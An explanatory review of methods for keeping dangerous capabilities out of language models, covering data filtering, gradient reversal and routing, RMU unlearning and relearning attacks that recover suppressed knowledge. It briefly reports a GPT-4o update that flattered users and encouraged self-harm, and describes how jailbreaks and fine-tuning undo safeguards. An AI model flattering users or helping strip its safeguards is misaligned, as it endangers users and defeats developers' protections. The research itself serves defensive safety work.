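# Suppressing Gradients or Deleting Data: Two Ways to Keep Capabilities out of Language Models

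## How a model acquires an unwanted capability, and what it means to keep one out

A language model, a program that continues text, gets nearly all of its knowledge from the text its developer trains it on. Some of that text teaches capabilities the developer doesn't want the model to have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. One way to keep such a capability out is to delete the text that teaches it before training starts. Another is to keep the text but control its gradients, which are the corrections each piece of text makes to the model. The developer can ignore these gradients, reverse them, or confine them to a part of the model that is later removed. A third method, post-hoc unlearning, trains a finished model further to remove knowledge it already has.

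### What happens in a training step

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's task is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. One example is the sentence "Leishmaniasis spreads through the bite of the sand fly", adapted from a news story among the sample documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). After "the bite of the sand", a half-trained model might give "fly" a probability of 2%. The loss is the penalty for that guess, calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. At 2% the loss is about 3.9, and at 60% it is about 0.5. The average loss over a long text is the standard measure of how well a model predicts that kind of text, and lower is better.

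The probabilities come out of the model's parameters (or weights), a store of numbers that runs from millions in small research models to trillions in the largest commercial ones. Running text through the parameters to get probabilities is the forward pass. The backward pass goes from the loss back to the parameters and works out, for each one, how much the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Training then moves every parameter a little way downhill:

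θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Pretraining repeats this update over billions or trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure on much less text, starting from the pretrained parameters. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

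This procedure does not separate learning medicine from learning English. The step that makes "fly" more likely after "sand" also adjusts parameters used for grammar and general knowledge about insects, and the model's knowledge of leishmaniasis accumulates from many such steps over many documents. Sometimes a model can learn a capability from very little data. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned from English pages but could still produce some basic French, apparently because a few of those pages contained a stray French phrase. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) raises a harder problem, which is that a model might infer something dangerous from documents that are each harmless. Nobody has a theory that predicts when this will happen.

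### Why developers do not simply teach the model to refuse

Developers mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but they do this by fine-tuning it at the end of training, which leaves the underlying knowledge in its parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over capabilities that it rarely alters. Users get past the wrapper with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering anyway. Attempts to remove the knowledge after training have also gone badly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives this difficulty as one reason the AI company Anthropic tried removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training.

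A company that runs its model on its own servers has other defences. It can screen questions and answers, ban users, and withdraw a model that behaves badly, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. A company that publishes the weights loses these defences, because anyone can then run the model without the screening, fine-tune it on whatever they like and share the result. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI did publish. That model had more than 3 million downloads a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

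They also concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is therefore to make the safeguards harder to undo, and how hard that is depends partly on whether the knowledge is missing or merely hidden. Reviving hidden knowledge may take a handful of examples, whereas teaching a subject from nothing takes good teaching material, which somebody has to find or write. As a rough guide to the price of such material, O'Brien and colleagues cite the more than $200,000 spent on making WMDP and its accompanying datasets. WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy built for research, is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

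Developers of open-weight models have begun to act on this reasoning. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it intended to publish. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, so it kept most of the hacking ability that the benchmark measures.

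All of this concerns knowledge and may not carry over to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing text works for precise facts, which come from a small fraction of documents. They suspect it fails for propensities such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can show without having learned anything in particular.

### The forget set and the retain set

The forget set F is the data that teach the capability the developer wants to keep out, and the retain set R is the data that teach everything the model should still be able to do. In principle, dividing the training data D is easy, because the retain set is everything outside the forget set, R = D ∖ F.

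Someone has to decide what goes into F, because there is no ready list of the documents that teach a capability. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must not help with bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well, a question no algorithm can settle. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied the seemingly easier case of requests that a model stop reproducing a particular song or book. They still found that the choice of forget set determines both what the model can forget and what else gets damaged. When they chose the set with the evaluation in mind, the model almost entirely stopped continuing the requested texts, but it also lost much of its ability to continue texts that nobody had asked it to forget.

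Researchers usually sort the data with a classifier, a smaller program that scores text for relevance to the unwanted topic. Its mistakes, called label noise, matter a great deal when choosing between deleting data and redirecting gradients.

### Absent, latent and erased knowledge

Suppose a model fails to say which insect spreads leishmaniasis. There are at least three explanations:

- **Absent:** the model never learned it, because the relevant text never shaped its parameters.
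- **Latent:** the parameters still hold the information, but it does not come out in ordinary use. A cleverer prompt or a little fine-tuning would bring it back.
- **Erased:** the model did learn it, and some later operation destroyed what it had learned.

If erasure were perfect, no test could distinguish a model whose knowledge of a fact had been erased from one that had never learned it. In practice, a developer who deletes the text before training has to worry about what the filter missed, while one who trains on the text and removes the knowledge afterwards must also show that the removal reached all of it. Erasure can also be partial. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places a stage of weakened but recoverable knowledge between merely not outputting the knowledge and truly forgetting it, and considers true forgetting in large language models an unsolved problem.

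An experiment in *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) shows how little a model's answers reveal about which state it is in. Kaleem invented 156 people, taught two small models the birth cities of 108 of them, and then tried to make the models forget 48 of those 108. For comparison, Kaleem trained further copies from the same starting point without any record of the 48, so these copies had certainly never learned those birth cities. Another group of models learned the facts and then went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, meaning that the first layers to process the text were kept unchanged. Because those layers still processed every input exactly as before, the birth cities still had to be stored there, whatever the model answered.

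The suppressed models and those that never learned the facts were nearly indistinguishable by their answers alone. Kaleem measured the separation with AUROC, a statistic where 0.5 means no better than a coin toss and 1 means perfect separation, and got values between 0.51 and 0.58, even with reworded questions. The facts were artificial and the models tiny by current standards, but one clear case is enough to show that a model can hold a fact and answer like one that never had it. Telling the two apart requires examining the model's internals or using a relearning attack, which means fine-tuning the model on the forbidden subject and measuring how fast the knowledge appears.

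### The never-trained model as a yardstick

Kaleem's ignorant models are an example of the usual yardstick in this field, a model trained without the forget set and otherwise in the same way. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match it. Training involves chance, so their definition compares the whole spread of models that each procedure could produce:

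Dist( 𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R) ) ≤ τ

Θ′ is the model after unlearning, Θ_R is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and 𝓛 is the probability distribution over possible outcomes. Dist is a measure of the distance between the two distributions, in parameters or in behaviour. τ is the maximum acceptable distance, and in exact unlearning the distance is zero.

A model can therefore do too badly on the forget set. A model that never read the forget set will still answer some questions correctly from what it learned elsewhere, so a model that refuses every question is easy to distinguish from it. Kaleem found the same problem in the probabilities, where the never-taught version of GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, while the two suppressed versions gave it −46 and −28. Lack of knowledge about a person would not make their true birthplace so improbable. Some of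 the drop was general damage, since unlearning also lowered the probability of correct answers about invented people whom no model had studied, but part of it was specific to the forgotten people.

Matching a model that was never trained on the unwanted data is evidence that a capability has been removed, but not that the result is safe. If the retain set is enough to teach something dangerous, the never-trained model will be dangerous too. That model is also itself a product of data deletion. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a way of confining unwanted knowledge to removable parameters. They did not expect it to beat perfect filtering, because they were trying to imitate a perfectly filtered model. Altering gradients can outperform data deletion on this measure only where real filters are imperfect.

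Many pretraining studies also use an ordinary model, trained on all the data, as a reference point. For instance, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures how much fine-tuning an attacker needs before a protected model predicts medical text as well as the ordinary model does.

### Harmless stand-ins, and what they cost

Each of these reference models requires its own training run, so academic groups work with small models, which have little knowledge of weapons to remove. Rathi and Radford say they could not afford models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities. Even at Anthropic, the unfiltered model of Chen and colleagues scored 33.7% on questions about harmful knowledge, less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little measurable knowledge to filter out.

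So researchers pick a harmless subject that a small model can learn, and treat it as if it were forbidden.

| Study | Subject to keep out | Largest model (parameters) | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Loss, exam questions, free answers |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical text and on exam answers |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish | 64 million | Loss |
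| Shilov and colleagues | Biology in Wikipedia | 254 million | Loss |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | WMDP questions |

Medicine is a useful test subject because it is closely related to biology, which the model is supposed to keep, so any collateral damage shows up quickly. Spanish is useful because it is easy to tell from English, so an experimenter can deliberately mislabel a known share of the Spanish text and observe the effect.

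The most obvious limitation is the size of the models. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model, which would make it more than 400 times as large as the biggest model in the table. Results at a single small size are therefore weak evidence about such a system, though trends across several sizes are somewhat better.

The stand-ins are also far more common than the dangerous text they represent. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, and Shilov and colleagues accept that this is probably more than the share of dangerous text in a real training set. It is unclear which way this biases the results. A classifier has more examples to learn from when a subject is common, but it will also miss more documents about that subject. Casper and colleagues read the existing evidence as favourable to filtering out entire fields of science but unfavourable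 to filtering out niche topics. This is a little worrying because the knowledge that developers most want to exclude is often niche.

Most of these experiments estimate a model's skill from its loss. A higher loss on medical articles means that the model predicts medical text less well, but it might still help somebody with a medical question. A few tokens with extremely low probabilities can also raise the average loss by themselves. Rathi and Radford call loss a "useful proxy" but warn that it overstates the effect of methods that act directly on the loss, so they also gave their largest models exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues come closest to measuring a dangerous capability, but even they test whether a model can pick the right answer out of four, which is very different from testing whether it could help anyone build a weapon.

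A developer can delete the unwanted text, or keep it but alter its gradients. For each method, the question is whether the knowledge is absent from the finished model or still there and recoverable with a little more training.

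## What deletion, down-weighting, reversal and routing do to a training step

Deleting a document changes the data, whereas reversing or confining its gradient changes the arithmetic of training. The methods are easier to compare as settings of one update rule. In that rule, the developer multiplies each example's gradient by a weight and a mask before taking the step:

θ_new = θ_old − η Σᵢ wᵢ (mᵢ ⊙ ∇Lᵢ(θ_old))

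The sum runs over the examples in the current step, and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient from example i. The weight wᵢ is a number that scales the whole gradient. The mask mᵢ is a list with one entry per parameter, usually 0 or 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so an example has no effect on a parameter whose mask entry is 0. If every weight and every mask entry is 1, the rule is ordinary training.

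Deletion gives every example in the forget set a weight of 0. Down-weighting gives these examples a small positive weight, such as 0.1, and gradient ascent gives them a negative weight. Gradient routing keeps the weight at 1 but sets the mask to 0 everywhere except in a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. The weight can also vary from token to token, as in Rathi and Radford's work.

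Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, wrote several methods in nearly this form, as weights on the training text, when they tried to keep insults, personal data and badly formatted code out of small language models. Their filtering objective is zero for any document scoring below a threshold. Another method weights each sentence or line by a positive number that shrinks as its score gets worse. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) likewise treats gradient-ascent methods as weights on examples or tokens. Deletion frees up training budget, which a zero weight alone does not. Korbak and colleagues used that budget for extra passes through the remaining documents.

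### A model with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters, r and f, and its prediction is r + f. The unwanted fact is one training example with a target of 1, so a prediction of 1 means the model has learned the fact and 0 means it hasn't. The developer will keep r and can delete f. The loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − r − f)², the step size η is 0.5, and both parameters start at 0.

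For either parameter, the slope of the loss is minus the remaining error, −(1 − r − f). An ordinary step therefore moves a parameter by half the remaining error. Deletion, down-weighting and reversal need no removable part, so in those cases f stays at 0 and only r can move. Each repetition of the example then multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5w, so after n repetitions

r = 1 − (1 − 0.5w)ⁿ

| Method | Weight | Parameter that learns | Prediction after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After deleting f |
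|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | r | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Deletion | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Down-weighting | 0.1 | r | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reversal | −1 | r | −0.5 | −1.25 | −56.7 | −56.7 |
| Routing | 1 | f | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0 |

With deletion, r never changes. With routing, the model learns the fact as fast as in ordinary training, but all of the learning goes into f, so deleting f returns the prediction to 0.

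### Why a small positive weight only delays learning

With a weight of 0.1, the error shrinks by 5% with each repetition, so the model needs 14 repetitions to get halfway to the target, compared with one in ordinary training. The target is unchanged, so r still gets arbitrarily close to 1 if the example keeps recurring. In a large training set it usually does, because many documents state the same fact.

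Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in real networks. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how often a classifier answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the images, the weights no longer had any clear relation to the answers. On average, 82% of the models trained with 17 different weightings gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78% for runs that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is slightly inflated because each weighting was represented by the majority vote of nine runs, but there is still little sign of a lasting influence from the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained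 formally why the effect fades.

A weight does change the order in which a network learns things. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two of them with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. When the rare digits had more weight, the network learned the distinctions at a more even pace, with similar progress on common and rare digits by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, which like the toy uses squared error, the time to learn feature i is

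Tᵢ = 1 / (σᵢλᵢ)

where σᵢ measures how prominent the feature is in the data and λᵢ is the effective weight on it. Dividing the weight by ten multiplies the learning time by ten, and the end point is the same.

This result depends on the network having enough capacity to fit every example. Suppose r must also fit a second example with a target of 0 and a weight of 1. No value of r fits both, so if the unwanted example has weight w, training settles on r = w/(1 + w). That is 0.5 at full weight and 0.09 at a weight of 0.1, however long training lasts. A penalty on large parameters also pulls r towards 0, which is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding that such a penalty preserved some of the effect of the example weights.

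Competition for a language model's limited capacity can strongly affect what it learns. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text in varying proportions. This has the same average effect as varying the biographies' weight, since an example that appears a tenth as often is equivalent on average to one with a weight of 0.1. A 410-million-parameter model memorised almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. More training barely helped below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model trained with a 20% share still scored near zero after about 3,000 exposures to each biography.

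Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model with limited capacity stores whatever lowers its total loss most, and when the biographies fall below some share of the training data, using that capacity for other data lowers the loss more. So down-weighting can keep facts out of a model that is too small to hold them. But the threshold falls as models grow, so a weight that kept facts out of a small test model might let them into a larger one. Relying on training to end before the delayed learning is complete is also risky, because a larger training budget could let the model finish learning, and even a partly trained model would give an attacker a head start.

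### Why reversal has no natural stopping point

A negative weight makes the error grow instead of shrink. The first reversed step moves r from 0 to −0.5, where the error is 1.5, so the second step is larger and moves r to −1.25. The error grows by 50% with each step, without limit.

Gradient ascent on the loss used for language models behaves somewhat differently but doesn't stop either. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct token, an ordinary step raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the increases shrink as the model learns and p approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers the score in the same proportion, so the decreases grow towards their maximum size as p approaches 0. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) explains that the objective has no stationary point, where the gradient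 would be zero and training could stop.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that this divergence grows at most linearly with the number of steps, which is slower than the toy example's exponential growth but still fast enough to ruin a model. In its experiments, applying gradient ascent alone to a finished model briefly improved forgetting and then made it worse, while the model's general usefulness fell to zero and its output became gibberish. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that the network's weights and gradients can also grow without bound.

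One remedy is a negative weight that fades. Korbak and colleagues tested unlikelihood training, which rewards the model for giving probability to any token other than the unwanted one. It maximises α log(1 − p), where α is a constant, and a line of calculus shows that this is gradient ascent with the weight

w = −α p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the weight is −α, and at p = 0.01 it is about −0.01α. The method therefore pushes hard against tokens to which the model assigns a high probability and hardly at all against unlikely ones.

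Overshooting could also be useful. Suppose an attacker obtains the toy model and trains r normally on the forbidden example until the prediction is within 0.1 of the target. Starting from r = 0, where both deletion and routing leave it, this takes four steps. After ten reversed steps, it takes ten. Reversal could therefore make a model harder to train on the forbidden subject than one that had never been trained on it, which deletion could not do. But the protection is inefficient, since ten reversed steps add only six to the attacker's training.

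The reversed model still contains information about the fact, because anyone who knows that an untrained model predicts 0 can infer from the minus sign that the true answer is positive. A real network might also keep the fact in its lower layers, as Kaleem's suppressed models did, where an attacker could perhaps recover it quickly. The toy model cannot show this because it has only one place to store the fact.

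### Why routing should at best equal deletion

If the mask is complete and the labels are correct, the forget set never touches r, so deleting f leaves exactly the model that deleting the forget set would have produced. No method can do better in the toy, since r = 0 is already complete ignorance. Shilov and colleagues did not expect their own method to do better than deletion, and Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), who introduced the technique in *Gradient Routing*, likewise call filtering the "gold standard" of unlearning.

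Routing also yields a second model from the same training run, the one with f still in place, which a developer could offer to trusted users. It may also handle unlabelled forget data better. If f already predicts an unlabelled example, r has little error left to learn from, an effect called absorption.

Routing can fall short of deletion in several ways, one of which is a leaky mask. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called GRAM, whose mask is leaky on purpose. Data from a restricted subject always update that subject's removable module and, with a set probability, also update the shared part of the network. A higher probability makes the complete model better at the subject but the separation less clean. The probability was 0.3 in the paper's experiment on children's stories. In the toy example, if r receives 30% of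 each gradient and f receives all of it, r ends at about 0.23 and f at about 0.77. Unlike with down-weighting, r does not keep moving towards 1, because f soon removes the error that r would have learned from. But deleting f leaves a prediction of about 0.23 instead of 0.

Deleting f can also damage capabilities the developer wanted to keep. Suppose a retained example has a target of 1 and also runs through both parameters. Once f has reached 1, that example has no error left and doesn't update r, so deleting f destroys the retained prediction too. Shilov and colleagues prevent this by setting the removable parameters to zero whenever the model reads text labelled as retained, so that the rest of the network learns to predict that text without them. Cloud and colleagues instead repair the damage afterwards with a little fine-tuning on retained data.

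Cloud and colleagues define routing more broadly than the update rule above. They apply the mask to connections inside the network, only during the backward pass, and let it take any real value. Blocking a connection also changes the gradients of parameters further back, which Shilov and colleagues avoid by masking the parameters' own gradients. Cloud and colleagues also allow the ordinary parameters a learning rate "possibly below 0" on forget data, which combines routing with reversal.

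### Where the toy misleads

In the toy, the unwanted fact has r to itself. In a real network, almost every parameter helps with many subjects, so a step on one example changes the loss on others. For a small step on example A, the change in the loss on example B is approximately

ΔL_B ≈ −η w_A (m_A ⊙ ∇L_A) · ∇L_B

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is positive when the same parameter changes would lower both losses, as one would expect for medicine and biology. An ordinary step on a medical article then makes the model better at biology, and a reversed step makes it worse. Deleting the article causes neither change. Routing limits the effect to the removable parameters, provided the mask blocks updates to the others.

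In the toy model, a retained biology example could also use r, again with a target of 1. If reversed steps on medicine alternate with ordinary steps on biology, the first pair takes r from 0 to −0.5 and then up to 0.25, whereas the biology step alone would have taken it to 0.5. Each further pair reduces the error by a quarter, so r still approaches 1, and the model learns the medical fact through biology despite the reversal. If the reversed steps are more than twice as strong as the ordinary ones, r falls towards minus infinity and the model fails to learn the biology example too. Reversal can only be selective if the network has some parameters that matter for medicine and not for biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network may lack these early in pretraining, in which case gradient ascent would damage features that many subjects share.

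The update rule also leaves out the memory of earlier steps that popular optimizers such as AdamW keep. AdamW moves each parameter along a running average of its past gradients, so a parameter can keep moving when its mask is 0. It also divides the movement by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If a parameter receives gradients only from the unwanted subject, dividing all of them by ten changes almost nothing, because AdamW scales them back up. Down-weighting is then even weaker than the toy suggests. Roland and colleagues, following Shilov and colleagues, give each part of the network a separate optimizer. Glarou and Jaggi keep separate memories for ordinary and reversed steps.

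The toy is most misleading about deletion, because it assumes that a model trained without the forget set learns nothing that helps with it. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the codes that a small network learned for compressing and redrawing one half of a set of handwritten digits also worked well for the other half, which it had not been trained on. Roland and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed whole categories of story from the training data. Models that had never trained on stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training. Some transfer is expected here, because children's stories share most of their words and grammar.

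The overlap is more worrying for dangerous knowledge because general biology, as Cloud and colleagues point out, contains much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Deletion doesn't stop a model from learning this knowledge from the text that remains. Routing could help only if the relevant gradients went into the removable part of the model, including those from text that nobody had marked as dangerous. Reversal pushes against the knowledge wherever in the training data it came from, which Glarou and Jaggi give as a reason for adding reversed steps to a filtered training set.

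## Tests that tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge

Measuring a model's loss or scoring its exam answers takes little compute, but shows only how the model behaves now. A relearning attack, which fine-tunes the model on the forbidden subject, gives more evidence of what the model has stored, though the results are easy to misread.

### When a high loss does not mean ignorance

The usual first test measures the model's loss on unseen text from the forget domain. This works even on models too small to answer exam questions. But loss has no upper limit, so a model can score far worse than one that knows nothing. The models of Shilov and colleagues choose among 50,257 possible tokens, so a model that guessed evenly would have a loss of 10.8 on every token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7.

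Deleting part of a network can produce such tiny probabilities, so Shilov and colleagues use a correction called logit calibration. Logits are the scores that a language model converts into probabilities. After training, the researchers add one adjustable number to the score of each token in the vocabulary, and they choose these numbers to minimise

ℓ = ℓ_forget + 100 ℓ_retain

where the two terms are the losses on forget and retain text. The numbers are the same in every context. They can correct a model that treats the Spanish word "perro" as almost impossible, but they can't teach it when "perro" is likely to come next. If calibration removes most of a high loss, the model was mainly giving a whole group of words absurdly low scores. Shilov and colleagues calibrate their filtered models too, so that every method gets the same help.

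An average can also hide an uneven pattern. If 95 out of 100 tokens have a loss of 3 and the other five have a loss of 23, the average is 4, the same as if every token had a loss of 4. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted each token's loss and found moderate increases across many biology tokens, with no small group of extreme values. In a few example sentences that Roland and colleagues examined, the loss rose mostly on specialist words such as "latency" and "viral" and barely changed on ordinary words. Most words in a virology paper are ordinary English, so the average loss can make a model seem to know more about viruses than it does.

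### Turning a loss into a compute ratio

It is hard to say whether a loss of 4.0 is much worse than 3.2, because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later on. Roland and colleagues convert it into a compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training compute at which that model reached the same loss. They measure the ordinary model's loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve to the results:

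L(s) = A (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the data. Solving for s gives the step at which the ordinary model had a particular loss. The ratio is that step divided by the step that matches the ordinary model's final loss.

Suppose A is 8, s₀ is 0, α is 0.1 and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is about 3.18. If a filtered model has a loss of 4.0, the ordinary model reached that loss after (8/4)¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, so the filtered model's compute ratio is about 0.10. A loss of 5.0 would give a ratio of about 0.01. A ratio of 1 means a model predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model does.

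Rathi and Radford report the inverse of this number. Their largest model trained with token removal shows a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text, which corresponds to a compute ratio of about 0.00014. Their 30-fold slowdown for document filtering corresponds to about 0.03. They interpolate between measured points instead of fitting the curve above, and they study a different subject, so their results can be compared with Roland and colleagues' ratios only roughly at best.

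A model with a compute ratio of 0.10 has the same loss as an ordinary model stopped a tenth of the way through training, but it may contain suppressed knowledge of the subject.

### What exam scores can establish

The 4,157 questions in WMDP cover knowledge close to what a weapon-builder would need instead of the dangerous details, because publishing those would help attackers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the questions, warns that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. It treats a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the necessary knowledge.

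It is reasonable to infer from a low score that a model lacks the knowledge if the model answers as well as it can. The inference is much less safe after unlearning, which trains the model to stop giving the right answers. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that a model can pass tests of its outputs while recoverable traces of the knowledge remain in its internal states, and recommends comparing those states with those of a model retrained without the forget data.

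Testing a model with jailbreak prompts has the same limitation. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained small models to forget everything outside a chosen field, such as medicine. The success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts against a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 52.5% to zero. Part of the defence is a fixed refusal that replaces the model's answer whenever its predictions are close to uniform. The result is good evidence of what a user can get by prompting, but not of what the parameters contain.

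### How RMU scrambles knowledge

Many studies compare their results with RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which also comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes a finished model so that the hidden states at one chosen layer become useless for forget text but stay the same for other text. It minimises

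‖h(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h is the hidden state in the model under training, h₀ is the hidden state in an untouched copy, x_f is forget text and x_r is retain text. The symbol u stands for a random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α is the weight on preserving everything else. The first term pulls the hidden states for all forget text towards one meaningless point, and the second holds the others in place. An early version, called CUT, instead pushed the hidden states in a direction calculated from prompts that called the model a novice or an expert.

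RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. In Shilov and colleagues' 16-layer model, it updated layers 5 to 7 over 250 training steps. The other 13 layers kept whatever they had learned about biology, but the later ones received scrambled input. An attacker may therefore only need to undo the scrambling, which should take much less data than teaching the model biology.

RMU became the standard baseline largely because it needs little memory, works on models with 34 billion parameters and has public code. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU lowers biology scores on WMDP without lowering scores much on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects.

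Outperforming RMU shows little if RMU mostly hides knowledge. Researchers also run RMU in different ways. Glarou and Jaggi ran it on as much medical text as their own method used in its suppression steps, whereas Shilov and colleagues ran it on 250 small batches, so an advantage over RMU in one paper may not hold in another.

### Recovering facts that the attacker never supplied

If a model answers questions about leishmaniasis after a relearning attack trains it on articles about the disease, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the subject for the first time. The number of training steps can't distinguish these cases unless we know how many a model without that knowledge would need, and for most released models nobody has a copy without it for comparison.

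*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids the problem by splitting the removed facts into two groups. The attacker fine-tunes the model on one group and tests it on the other. The facts are independent, so knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. Consider whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, which is practically impossible to guess. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year is correct, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

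I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model. An attack that recovers the answer without being told it shows that the value is above zero.

Most of the experiments used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The facts came from three sources: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each test used five groups of 157 questions. After the model had unlearned all five, it was fine-tuned on four of them (628 questions) and tested on the fifth. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning attack and the test used multiple-choice questions.

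They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set. For the main comparison, they allowed each method to reduce accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. RMU and the gradient-ascent method lowered scores on the forget set as intended, but training on wrong answers worked less well.

The attack then brought accuracy on the 157 questions in the untouched fifth group back to at least 88% of the original model's, whichever method had been used. Practice with the question format cannot explain this result, because the original model had gone through the same fine-tuning. The 628 attack questions did not contain the dates needed to answer the other 157, so the model must already have had those dates in its weights. The fine-tuning had undone a general tendency to withhold or scramble such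 answers.

The model could have guessed some of the answers. If the original model scores 80% on four-choice questions, a model that guesses at random scores 25%, which counts as a recovery rate of 31%. The 88% figure should be compared with the rate for guessing rather than with zero, and it is still well above that rate. Deeb and Roger also ran the attack on a model that had never learned their invented birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. They had no equivalent control for the real facts, since every copy of Llama 3 had been trained on text about them. Historical dates are probably easier to guess than random birthdays, though hardly by enough to explain the 88% figure.

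More aggressive unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one test, the attack still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge after RMU was strengthened until accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%.

Results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, about what guessing would give. Knowledge added late in training may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Many unlearning benchmarks involve teaching a model invented facts and then removing them, so they may make a method look more robust than it is.

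Deeb and Roger also built a harder case, in which they knew the information was still there. They taught birthdays to the lower half of a model's layers, froze that half, and trained the upper half to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% for the others. The attack quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%.

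If this attack succeeds, it is strong evidence that the model stores the facts, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a model hid each fact in a different place, training on some might not reveal the others. The test also requires independent facts, so it cannot measure a skill such as programming, where learning to solve some problems helps a model solve others. This limitation matters for weapons, because helping someone make one presumably takes skill as well as facts.

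### More robust unlearning since 2024

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Erase or Hide?* that the knowledge comes back because unlearning mostly suppresses it rather than removing it. They measured how strongly each neuron, a single number in the model's internal states, pushed towards or away from the right answer. Unlearning usually strengthened the push away from that answer more than it weakened the push towards it.

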